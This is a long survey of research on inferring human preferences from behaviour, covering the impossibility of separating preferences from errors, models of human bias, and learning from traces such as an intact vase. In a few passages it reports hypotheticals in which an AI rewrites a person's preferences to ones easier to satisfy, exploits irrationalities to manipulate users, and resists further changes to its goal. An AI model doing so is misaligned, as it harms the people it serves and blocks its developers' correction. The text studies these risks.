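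A reader of that essay suggested comparing coffee with heroin. Perhaps a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and does so only because he can't wake up without it. Or perhaps people really want heroin, as their behaviour after trying it would suggest, and are mistaken in not starting. Each account fits all of a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Someone who only forecasts a person's purchases doesn't need to know whether such an account is right, but an assistant that buys things for that person does.

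The comparison with physics is less reassuring for questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The void theory implies that everything would have happened the same way, whatever anyone changed at the beginning. So physicists also need to separate laws from starting conditions correctly, but they can often test a proposed separation by setting up new conditions in an experiment. An experiment on a person only reveals more of her policy, which Theorem 1 already assumes we know.

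### People read each other well

People often work out what others want. To find out whether Alice is after Bob or the money, her friends could watch how she responds when he flirts with her, or how she plays after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but argues that her friends are relying on shared assumptions about how humans work. An agent could love Bob and still act in every situation exactly like someone who wants only money. Her friends would never consider this possibility because such an agent doesn't fit their idea of a human. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so their shared assumptions must go beyond simplicity and can't have come from observation.

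A few obvious assumptions might be enough to separate preferences from errors. A critic of Armstrong described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this one choice is enough to reject any theory on which people always want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong agreed that the standard degenerate pairs are easy to eliminate by assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But many other reward functions are also simpler than the right one, and each new rule excludes only some of them. Armstrong suspected that anyone who kept adding rules until only sensible answers remained would in effect have written out the right reward function by hand. The critic replied that a learner could generalise from a reasonably large set of examples. Neither had a proof, and the theorem doesn't establish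 how many assumptions are enough.

Alternatively, an AI could learn the assumptions that people already make about one another. Armstrong has described value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" for this reason, and has built a constructive programme on the idea. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic objected that a person's method for inferring preferences is as unidentifiable as the preferences. An observer who sees one person call another "greedy" still has to decide whether that was a sincere judgement, a mistake or an insult. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but did not consider either hopeless.

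How hard it is to separate preferences from errors may depend on how the mind is organised. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", are enough for an AI to start making sense of psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, seem to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. In that case, more reading might not help, because an AI that can't yet tell a sincere statement of preference from a boast will predict what people write without learning what they want. Armstrong does not claim to know which scenario is closer to the truth.

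### An alien who studies humans

Rohin Shah doubted that a really intelligent observer would fail to understand an unfamiliar mind. The observer could prioritize learning how that mind works, and be very cautious until then. Armstrong responded with a story about an alien studying humans.

The alien notices that people say different things in public and in private, and different things when emotional and when calm. Her own species tends to be sincere when emotional and in public, so she assumes humans are too. Plenty of evidence supports this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so their behaviour seems to match the praise.

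Correcting her is hard. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she treats the explanation as a polite convention. If people shout the correction in public, others contradict them, and the shouting sounds forced because they planned it calmly in private. She correctly concludes that an emotional public statement planned this way is about as sincere as a calm private one. But she already dismisses calm private statements, so this conclusion makes her less likely than ever to listen.

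The alien could test her theory by finding facts that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements are more accurate. This could well teach her when people lie about facts. It would help less with preferences, because nobody can check a statement such as "I would rather be healthy" against an independent record. A human psychologist who ran the same test would start with a human understanding of other people, which the alien lacks.

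The story does not prove Shah wrong. Armstrong distinguishes the claim that no observer could ever understand an alien mind from the weaker claim that a capable observer might fail to do so in a reasonable time, and is unsure whether the problem is solvable. The alien also seems overconfident, whereas Shah's observer would be cautious, and the theorem is a good reason for caution. But caution only limits the damage from a wrong interpretation, and the observer would still need some reason to prefer the right one.

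### Does a complete model of the brain contain the answer?

Some people object that they know their own preferences, and that this knowledge must be somewhere in their brains. A perfect simulation of a brain would then contain it too, so an observer with access to the simulation should be able to find it.

Theorem 1 does not rule out inferring preferences from internal structure, because it concerns policies, and different internal structures can produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two programs that Alice might be running in the poker game. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader of the programs would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. But that conclusion relies on labels in the code, such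 as "chance of winning", and a brain has no such labels.

Armstrong nevertheless holds that preferences are an interpretation of a system and not a fact about it, so even a complete description of a brain would leave them open. This claim rests on an example rather than a proof. In the example, a machine presses button 1 until somebody presses button X. It then switches to button 2, and each further press of X makes it switch again. That is its entire program, yet it fits three interpretations. The machine may want to press button 1, in which case X overrides its wishes like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 2, in which case X releases it from a constraint. Or it may always want what it is doing, in which case X changes what it wants.

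Armstrong and Mindermann reject using biological benefit to infer people's preferences, because this assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for. For the machine, this approach would mean treating it as an animal and asking which button benefits it biologically. The example is also very simple, since a machine with three buttons has no memories, plans or regrets. A human brain may contain much more evidence for one interpretation.

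Deciding what counts as an override matters in practice because an AI could have its own version of button X. Suppose leaving a woman alone is worth 5 by her present preferences. The AI could instead alter her so that she spends her life happily counting pebbles, which is worth 4.8 by her present preferences and 10 by the new ones. If the AI assigns a 10% probability to the new preferences being legitimately hers, the expected value of altering her is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32. This is more than 5, so the AI alters her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can happen whenever the AI can choose new preferences that are easy enough to satisfy.

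A simulation would reproduce whatever leads the woman to say that she wants to eat less sugar, including any knowledge she has of her own preferences. An observer would still have to identify the relevant process among everything else in her brain and decide whether to trust it. Even the order of the questions can change how people report their own values. If preferences are mental states, as Hausman believes, there may well be a fact about which process is the right one. Recordings of her brain could then provide evidence about that fact, but only if the observer already had some idea of what a preference looks like in a brain.

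### From is to ought

Armstrong and Mindermann also express their comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains her behaviour, an observer has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. P(p) is the prior probability of planner p, before anyone observes her behaviour, and the left-hand side cannot be calculated without it. Normative assumptions provide this prior, for example by giving more weight to planners that are at least weakly rational.

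Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, extends the comparison to every method that learns values from data. Someone who ranks option A above option B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, following a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence what the AI does later, and the data are the same in every case. Spizzirri argues that researchers who assume people have a utility function, and then estimate it, are making a normative commitment and presenting it as a modelling choice.

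The comparison with Hume conflates two problems. Whether someone misunderstood the options is a psychological fact, which we might learn from other evidence even if we can't learn it from her ranking. Even if everyone knew her preferences, there would still be the moral question of whether an assistant ought to give her what she wants. Hume's point clearly applies to the moral question, but it applies to inferring preferences only to the extent that calling something a mistake is a value judgement. It arguably is one in the case of the man who can't wake up without coffee, but much less so for someone who eats wasabi thinking it is avocado.

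A normative assumption doesn't have to specify the planner completely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning to act well. In one version they assume only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero with experience, and in another that her behaviour gradually approaches the Boltzmann formula. In each setting they either prove guarantees for methods of learning her preferences or show that no guarantee is possible. Neither assumption holds for the woman at the bakery if she wants health and never becomes less impulsive.

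## Inference that assumes or learns a model of human error

The obvious response to the impossibility theorem is to assume something about the mistakes people make. Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that finding the right assumption is most of the difficulty. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this problem "easy" because the observer has all the data and computation it could need, but he thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

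Christiano called the error model "the main affair" in inferring preferences, not "an afterthought". In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but an assistant with a perfectly accurate model of a person's choices could only imitate her, mistakes included. To improve on her choices, it needs a model of her mistakes that shows which choices to discard.

The error models then in use were simple, such as random noise in the observations or random choices that favoured better actions. Christiano doubted that a realistic error model would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Evolution shaped human decision-making for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what a brain optimises may be reproductive success, which most people would not want an assistant to pursue for them. Christiano thought cognitive scientists might eventually find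 a better answer, but would more likely find that the question was not well defined.

Simple error models can still be good enough in narrow domains where people act almost rationally. Christiano's example was driving from one place to another, and Google Maps has since used inverse reinforcement learning for this on a huge scale. He expected simple error models to fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often attribute even apparent randomness to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, which leaves no errors to model.

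### Temptation on the way to a café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in its model of human error. The simulated person multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting, and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose that k = 1 and that eating cake is worth 10 to the woman at the bakery when she eats it and −12 an hour later. Six hours ahead, she values buying cake at 10/7 − 12/8, or about −0.07, so she plans to walk past. At the door she values it at 10 − 12/2 = 4, so she usually buys it. Without discounting, the cake is worth −2, so an observer with this model can conclude that she would be better off without cake even though she usually buys it.

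The model includes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A "naive" person doesn't foresee that they will change their mind, so they take the shortest route to a vegetarian café, pass a donut shop and give in. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given a sequence of moves on a small map, the program calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type.

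If someone heads for the café but ends up eating donuts, the program infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts. The longer route is also ambiguous. If it passes a closed noodle shop, the person may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges in three experiments:

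- They told 120 people that the walker knew which places were open, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These judges gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations for one of the two routes. False beliefs and ordinary preferences came up more often than temptation. For each route, the program and the judges had the same top three explanations.
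- Fifty people saw three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges agreed. A version without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

The 54 per cent in the third result had a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. More importantly, agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions about people match theirs. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted future work to use a different standard. Their model also treats undiscounted value as what the person really wants. Someone who thought the choice at the donut shop showed what the person really wanted could build a different model that fits the same walks.

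### Learning the biases from data

An assistant that assumes the wrong human bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Psychologists call this underestimate the planning fallacy. An assistant that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

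Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy, then worked backwards through it to find the rewards behind other policies. They still needed assumptions because of the impossibility theorem. Both of their methods assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. One also required the person's true rewards for some tasks. The other assumed that the person was close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

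They tested both methods on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares, using 8,000 demonstrations. The twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator included short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, with and without Boltzmann noise. They scored each method by the reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum possible.

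| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but it recovered almost nothing without known rewards or a rational starting point. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent because it correctly assumed optimality, while the two learned planners scored about 87 and 86 per cent. The exact planner scored only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational.

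The experiment also supports Christiano's point about accuracy. For the optimal demonstrator, the method with no rational start predicted 72 per cent of moves on new maps, more than any other method, but earned only 2.6 per cent of the reward. The exact planner predicted 26 per cent of moves and earned 98.1 per cent of the reward. Prediction scores are a rough guide because several moves are often equally good. Still, choosing the method that predicted best would have revealed almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

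No people took part, and a real person's biases may differ between tasks. Someone who is impulsive about cake, for example, may be very careful with money.

### A limit on how badly people choose

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require the observer to state only an upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, with its own ε for each demonstrator and no description of the errors themselves. The method assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward function.

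Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that none is negative and they add up to 1 over all pairs of state and action. They summarise behaviour as an occupancy d, the share of time someone spends on each pair, with later times counting for less. Multiplying each share by its reward and adding up gives r·d, the average reward. The shortfall is

SubOpt(r, d) = max over d′ of r·d′ − r·d

where d′ ranges over all possible behaviour. This is regret, measured as an average instead of a total. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that respects all the bounds:

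R(D) = { r : SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k }

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and shrinks it only if that person's shortfall exceeds their ε under at least one of the remaining reward functions.

At the bakery, let cake be worth x and going home 1 − x. The woman buys cake seven times in ten, so her shortfall is 0.3(2x − 1) if she prefers cake and 0.7(1 − 2x) if she prefers going home. What an observer can conclude depends on ε:

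| Stated bound ε | Values of x that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.1 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 0.7 or more | 0 to 1 |

If she wants only to avoid cake, then x = 0 and her shortfall is 0.7. An observer who assumes a bound of 0.3 rules this out without further evidence, and an observer who allows for it learns nothing from her choices. More generally, average reward lies between 0 and 1, so no shortfall can exceed 1, and setting ε = 1 excludes no reward function, whatever the person does.

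Changing the bounds can reverse the conclusion. Suppose she always declines cake when she orders at noon and always buys it at the door, and the observer treats these as the choices of two demonstrators. With ε = 0.1 for noon and 1 for the door, x is at most 0.55. Swapping the bounds makes x at least 0.45. An observer using the first set of bounds will tend to conclude that she wants to go home, while one using the swapped bounds will tend to conclude that she wants cake.

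Her behaviour can't show which observer is right. It can't even show that a bound is false, because a constant reward function satisfies every bound. The bound is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a modest one, since a single number is much easier to state and debate than a theory of human psychology.

Kim and colleagues prove how much the observer recovers if the bounds are true. Let d* be the behaviour of someone who has the same preferences and makes no mistakes. The gap is the most that d* falls short of optimal under any reward function still in the set. If the gap is zero, d* is optimal under every remaining reward function.

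The first guarantee is

Gap ≤ min ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε )

The minimum is over all demonstrators and weighted mixtures of them, and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. For example, suppose the woman would ideally always go home, but at noon she chooses to go home 95 per cent of the time. The differences add up to 0.1, so with a bound of 0.05 the gap is at most 0.15.

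The second guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. A reward function is wrong if d* falls short by more than δ under it, and correct if it makes d* optimal. For each wrong reward function, there must be a correct one and a demonstrator such that the demonstrator's shortfall under the correct one is within δ of the stated bound, and switching to the wrong one increases the ideal person's advantage over that demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward function then exceeds the bound, which rules that function out. Under every reward function that remains, d* falls short by at most δ. People with different skills can therefore jointly reveal a reward function that none of them pursues well, but only if the bounds are fairly tight as well as true.

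Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. They compared the method with maximum entropy, a standard method related to the Boltzmann approach. The numbers show how far ideal behaviour under the inferred reward function falls short, so lower is better.

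| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy did badly because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators ignored most of the portals. Kim and colleagues also give a case with two actions, where one person nearly always takes the better action and a crowd always takes the worse one. If the crowd is large enough, maximum entropy favours the worse action. The crowd does not change the feasible set, because everyone in it has ε = 1, which means the method ignores them.

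In another experiment, a small language model was trained on arithmetic problems using five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. Given a correct answer and a nearly correct one, the model favoured the correct answer 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent with maximum entropy and 50 per cent for guessing.

The experimenters knew the right answer in both tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that when the bounds are unknown, one can start with loose bounds and tighten them while checking performance. This works if performance can be measured reliably, but for a person's preferences, measuring it would already require knowing what the person wants.

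### Someone who is still learning

An observer can assume that a person's errors shrink over time, rather than that they stay within a bound at each moment. The table shows what an observer could then recover from each of the learners that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero.

| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Learner approaching Boltzmann |
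|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| Boltzmann choice probabilities implied by the true rewards | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of each reward | Impossible | Possible |

An observer can recover a no-regret learner's best action with almost no work by assuming that the latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), then copying the learner's previous choice each time loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. With f(T) = √T, the loss over 10,000 choices is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

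A lack of regret doesn't show how strong a person's preferences are. Suppose a woman buys almond cake from the first evening and never tries anything else. She has no regret if almond is the only cake she likes or if she likes all cakes equally, so when the almond cake sells out, an assistant won't know whether a lemon one would do.

A Boltzmann learner can reveal more about her rewards than a learner who stops making mistakes, because she keeps choosing inferior options and chooses the worst ones least often. An observer who knows β can therefore estimate her rewards, up to a constant, from how often she picks each option. The average error shrinks as her estimates improve, though the guarantee is weaker when she rarely picks some options.

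In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person with confirmation bias, who discounts bad experiences with an option more heavily the better she expects it to be. They prove that, with suitable starting beliefs, she has some chance of settling permanently on an inferior option. An observer who assumed she was a no-regret learner would then wrongly infer that she likes that option best.

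They also study a simpler bias that doesn't depend on what she expects. Suppose 40 per cent of the bakery's cakes are good, but she remembers half of the bad ones as good. She then remembers 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 of the cakes as good. With the same starting beliefs and way of choosing, she behaves exactly like an unbiased woman whose bakery makes good cakes 70 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two women apart.

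The observer can test for confirmation bias by making every cake bad for long enough. An unbiased customer learns to go elsewhere, while a customer with confirmation bias who was confident enough at the start explains the bad cakes away and keeps coming. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two with any desired reliability. Nobody has shown whether the observer could do so by watching alone. The test can fail for the simpler kind of bias, such as when someone sometimes remembers good cakes as bad but always remembers bad ones correctly.

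The test is also hard to apply to preferences, because the observer must already know what counts as a bad outcome for her. If she goes to the bakery to see a friend who works there, she will keep going however many bad cakes she gets, and the test will wrongly label her biased.

### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer with a perfect model of human error sees only a small part of what a person values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He can infer this because a scorpion would threaten things that almost everyone values, such as health.

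De Font-Reaulx proposes that AI systems should make the same kind of inference. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of another outcome x, given the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −10 and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −1 − (−3) = 2.

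An observer who knows only that Miriam likes being vaccinated might book her an injection against a strain that has died out. An observer who also knows why she likes it would see that this injection has no value to her, and could infer that she would want to avoid a colleague with flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard utility functions leave out this information because they represent how much someone values an outcome but not why.

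Knowing a person's other values can also help an observer identify mistakes. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf and the observer knows that he hates anchovies, he probably picked up the wrong can. Similarly, if the woman at the bakery exercises daily and pays for regular health checks, this is some evidence that she bought the cake on impulse. But the observer has to assume that her exercise reflects her values better than buying cake does. If the observer wrongly assumes that the cake reflects her values, this error can lead to others, such as concluding that she would oppose a tax on sugar.

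De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an assistant should do when a person's value depends on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, an assistant that fully understands this still has to decide whether to buy them cigarettes.

### Learning the errors before the preferences

A model of human error is also useful to a system that doesn't aim to serve people's interests. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their preferences. A system that knows only people's preferences has to offer them something of value to achieve its goal, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit them and give nothing in return.

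They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 new videos each day and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five relate to irrationalities, such as susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance of watching to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the mismatch with the user's preferences and Δ_p the mismatch with their irrationalities. The user benefits only from a match with their preferences, and zero represents the value of doing something else instead.

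On average across 150 users, a system with information about both their preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points worse off per video. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got them to finish 46 per cent and left them about 3 points better off per video. Two other systems started with partial information, one about preferences and the other about irrationalities. They were equally good at getting people to watch, but the one that started with irrationalities did more harm at first. As each learned the information it lacked, both approached the behaviour of the system that had full information.

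The simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the numbers and assumed that exploiting an irrationality has no value to the user. It also shows that if the system's goal is still to maximise viewing, learning preferences first only delays the harm.

Their broader concern is an AI still in development. Engineers are unlikely to write down every normative assumption correctly at the first attempt, so they will try some, see what the system does and revise them. Until they finish, the system has the wrong goal. If it has already learned how people err, it may be able to manipulate them, and it may have a reason to prevent further changes to its goal.

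Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that an AI learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument that behaviour reveals values only through a model of error. The first of Shah and colleagues' methods learns the planner before it infers any unknown rewards, which is the order Gorman and Armstrong warn against. Learning preferences first isn't entirely safe either, because knowing what people want makes their behaviour easier to predict. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions.

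## Inferring preferences from what a person left behind

So far the observer has been able to watch people act, but sometimes the observer arrives too late and finds only a room as somebody left it. That person may be out for the day or may never act again.

Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, describe walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would start moving more carefully, even if they had never seen one before. They would realize that someone had stacked the cards, and that nobody would go to so much trouble without caring about the result. Even someone who wanted to knock it down would know that doing so was destructive.

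An unbroken vase is a less obvious trace, because nobody appears to have done anything to it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the same room for some time, and if she hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The robot can therefore infer that she wants it intact. It learns little about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way. Traces like the vase are especially useful for learning what not to do, since people easily forget to state preferences that the world already satisfies.

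### Adding up the possible pasts

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes each state s by features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight, so that R(s) = θ · f(s). The robot has to find the weights θ. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and acted for a known number of steps, and that it knows how the world responds to her actions. It can then calculate how probable the present state s₀ would be under any θ:

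P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. To get the probability of one sequence, the robot multiplies the probabilities of its starting state, of each action given θ, and of each action's result.

Suppose Alice crosses the room once a day for two days, starting with an intact vase. She can go round the vase or straight through it, which breaks it for good. The only feature is whether the vase is broken, and she gets reward θ after each crossing if it is broken. The table shows the probability of each past under three values of θ, assuming she plans ahead and β = 1.

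| What Alice did | Vase afterwards | Indifferent (θ = 0) | Wants it intact (θ = −1) | Wants it broken (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went round it twice | Intact | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Went round it, then through it | Broken | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Went through it on the first day | Broken | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

If the robot finds the vase intact, only the first row fits, and its probability is highest under θ = −1. If the robot finds the vase broken, the other two rows both fit. Their probabilities add up to 0.75 if Alice is indifferent, 0.39 if she wants the vase intact, and 0.95 if she wants it broken. A broken vase is therefore weak evidence that Alice wanted it broken, because she would probably have broken it even if she were indifferent.

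RLSP doesn't try every θ. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that makes s₀ more probable. When actions have certain results, as here, that direction is

(average feature total in the pasts that fit) − (feature total expected under the current θ)

θ starts at 0 and the vase is found intact. It must have been intact after both crossings, so the first total is 0. If Alice were indifferent, the vase would be broken with probability 0.5 after the first crossing and 0.75 after the second, so the second total is 1.25. The difference is −1.25, and a step size of 0.8 moves θ to −1. This raises the probability of finding the vase intact from 0.25 to 0.61.

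Further steps would keep lowering θ, because the more Alice hates broken vases, the better her preference explains an intact one. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior that favours small weights. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, θ settles at about −0.73. The intact vase makes θ negative, but the strength of the inferred preference depends partly on the prior.

### Five small worlds

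Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simulated grids. The present state usually scores highest under an inferred reward, so a robot that followed that reward alone would often do nothing. They therefore also gave the robot an incomplete instruction, usually to reach the purple door, and had it maximise a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward for following the instruction. The table shows the results when the robot knew where Alice had started.

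| World | What the robot found | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | An intact vase | Broken vases are bad | Went round the vase |
| Toy train | A train running on its track | Broken trains and vases are bad, but the train's position doesn't matter | Avoided both |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that had been empty | Apples in baskets are good | Picked more apples without being told to |
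| Batteries | A running train and one battery fewer | A running train is good and spare batteries are bad | Put the last battery in the train |
| Faraway vase | An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

In the battery world, the robot behaved correctly even though its inference about Alice's preferences was partly wrong. Alice used a battery because she wanted the train to run, but a dislike of batteries would explain the missing battery almost as well.

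Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two methods that don't infer what Alice wants. One penalises any change in the features, and its robot immediately broke the train to stop the train's position from changing. The other penalises actions that make other states harder to reach, and it protected the train. Neither method picked apples, and neither kept the train powered when the instruction mentioned only the door. But both avoided the faraway vase, because they don't need evidence that Alice cared about it.

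With RLSP, the robot also avoided breaking the faraway vase when it didn't know where Alice had started and treated every position as equally likely. From some of those positions, her shortest route would have run through the vase. The robot did better with less information only because it considered opportunities to break the vase that Alice never had.

### Simulating the past backwards

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the sum with a sample of likely pasts. They trained one neural network to guess which action led to a given state, and another to guess the state before that action. Alternating between the two produces a past one step at a time, working backward from the present.

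The Deep RLSP algorithm also learns its own features, using a network that compresses states and then reconstructs them. The algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state, then forwards from the start of each simulated past, using the behaviour that its current reward estimate would produce. It raises the reward weights of features that are more common in the backward simulations and lowers those of features that are more common in the forward ones. For example, if the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase is intact in the backward simulations and broken in the forward ones, so the algorithm raises the weight on an intact vase.

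Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. They first trained a policy on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP one or more states from that policy's behaviour. For comparison, they tried rewarding similarity to the observed state without considering how it came about. The table shows the true reward each method earned from a single state.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the observed state |
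|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Make a "cheetah" run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Make it run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The last two columns average only three runs, which in some cases varied widely. Still, the simple comparison earned more in three of the four tasks, so the past adds little when the present state already shows what the robot is doing. Each state included every joint's speed as well as its position, which makes running easy to recognise.

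Simulating the past mattered more for unusual skills. From one state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. The similarity method didn't learn anything similar, judging by videos. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the original jump closely. A single state of a cheetah in mid-air at high speed doesn't show what the rest of the jump looks like.

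The experiments used no human behaviour, and the robot that learned had the same body as the one it learned from. More worryingly for ambitious value learning, the rewards inferred for balancing and jumping worked only when the robot optimised them weakly. Further optimisation made it jump erratically, fall over or do forward flips. Lindner and colleagues saw early signs that more training during learning would reduce this problem, but testing this properly would have required too much computation. They also had to limit the simulated pasts to ten steps, because errors in the backward model built up over longer ones.

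### How people read traces

Psychologists have studied the same kind of inference in people. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants 23 plans of a room with doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door someone had used and which goal they were heading for. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.94 with a model that added up the possible walks, much as RLSP does. The correlation was lower (0.76) when another group judged whether two piles came from one person or two.

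Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, greatly reduced the computation this kind of inference needs by borrowing methods that graphics software uses to trace light backwards from a camera. The earlier approach needed more than 300,000 simulated walks per goal, while theirs needed about ten. In one task, someone spelling a word with blocks has to leave before finishing, and the observer guesses the word from the blocks on the table. Judgements from 200 participants again correlated strongly with the model's.

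Chandra and colleagues also dropped two of RLSP's assumptions. Their observer doesn't need to know how long the person has been acting, and the person can still be partway to the goal when the observer sees the scene. Instead, they assume that the person has a single goal, and they test each candidate goal from a list. This is enough to tell which gem someone is after, but it doesn't rank all possible outcomes.

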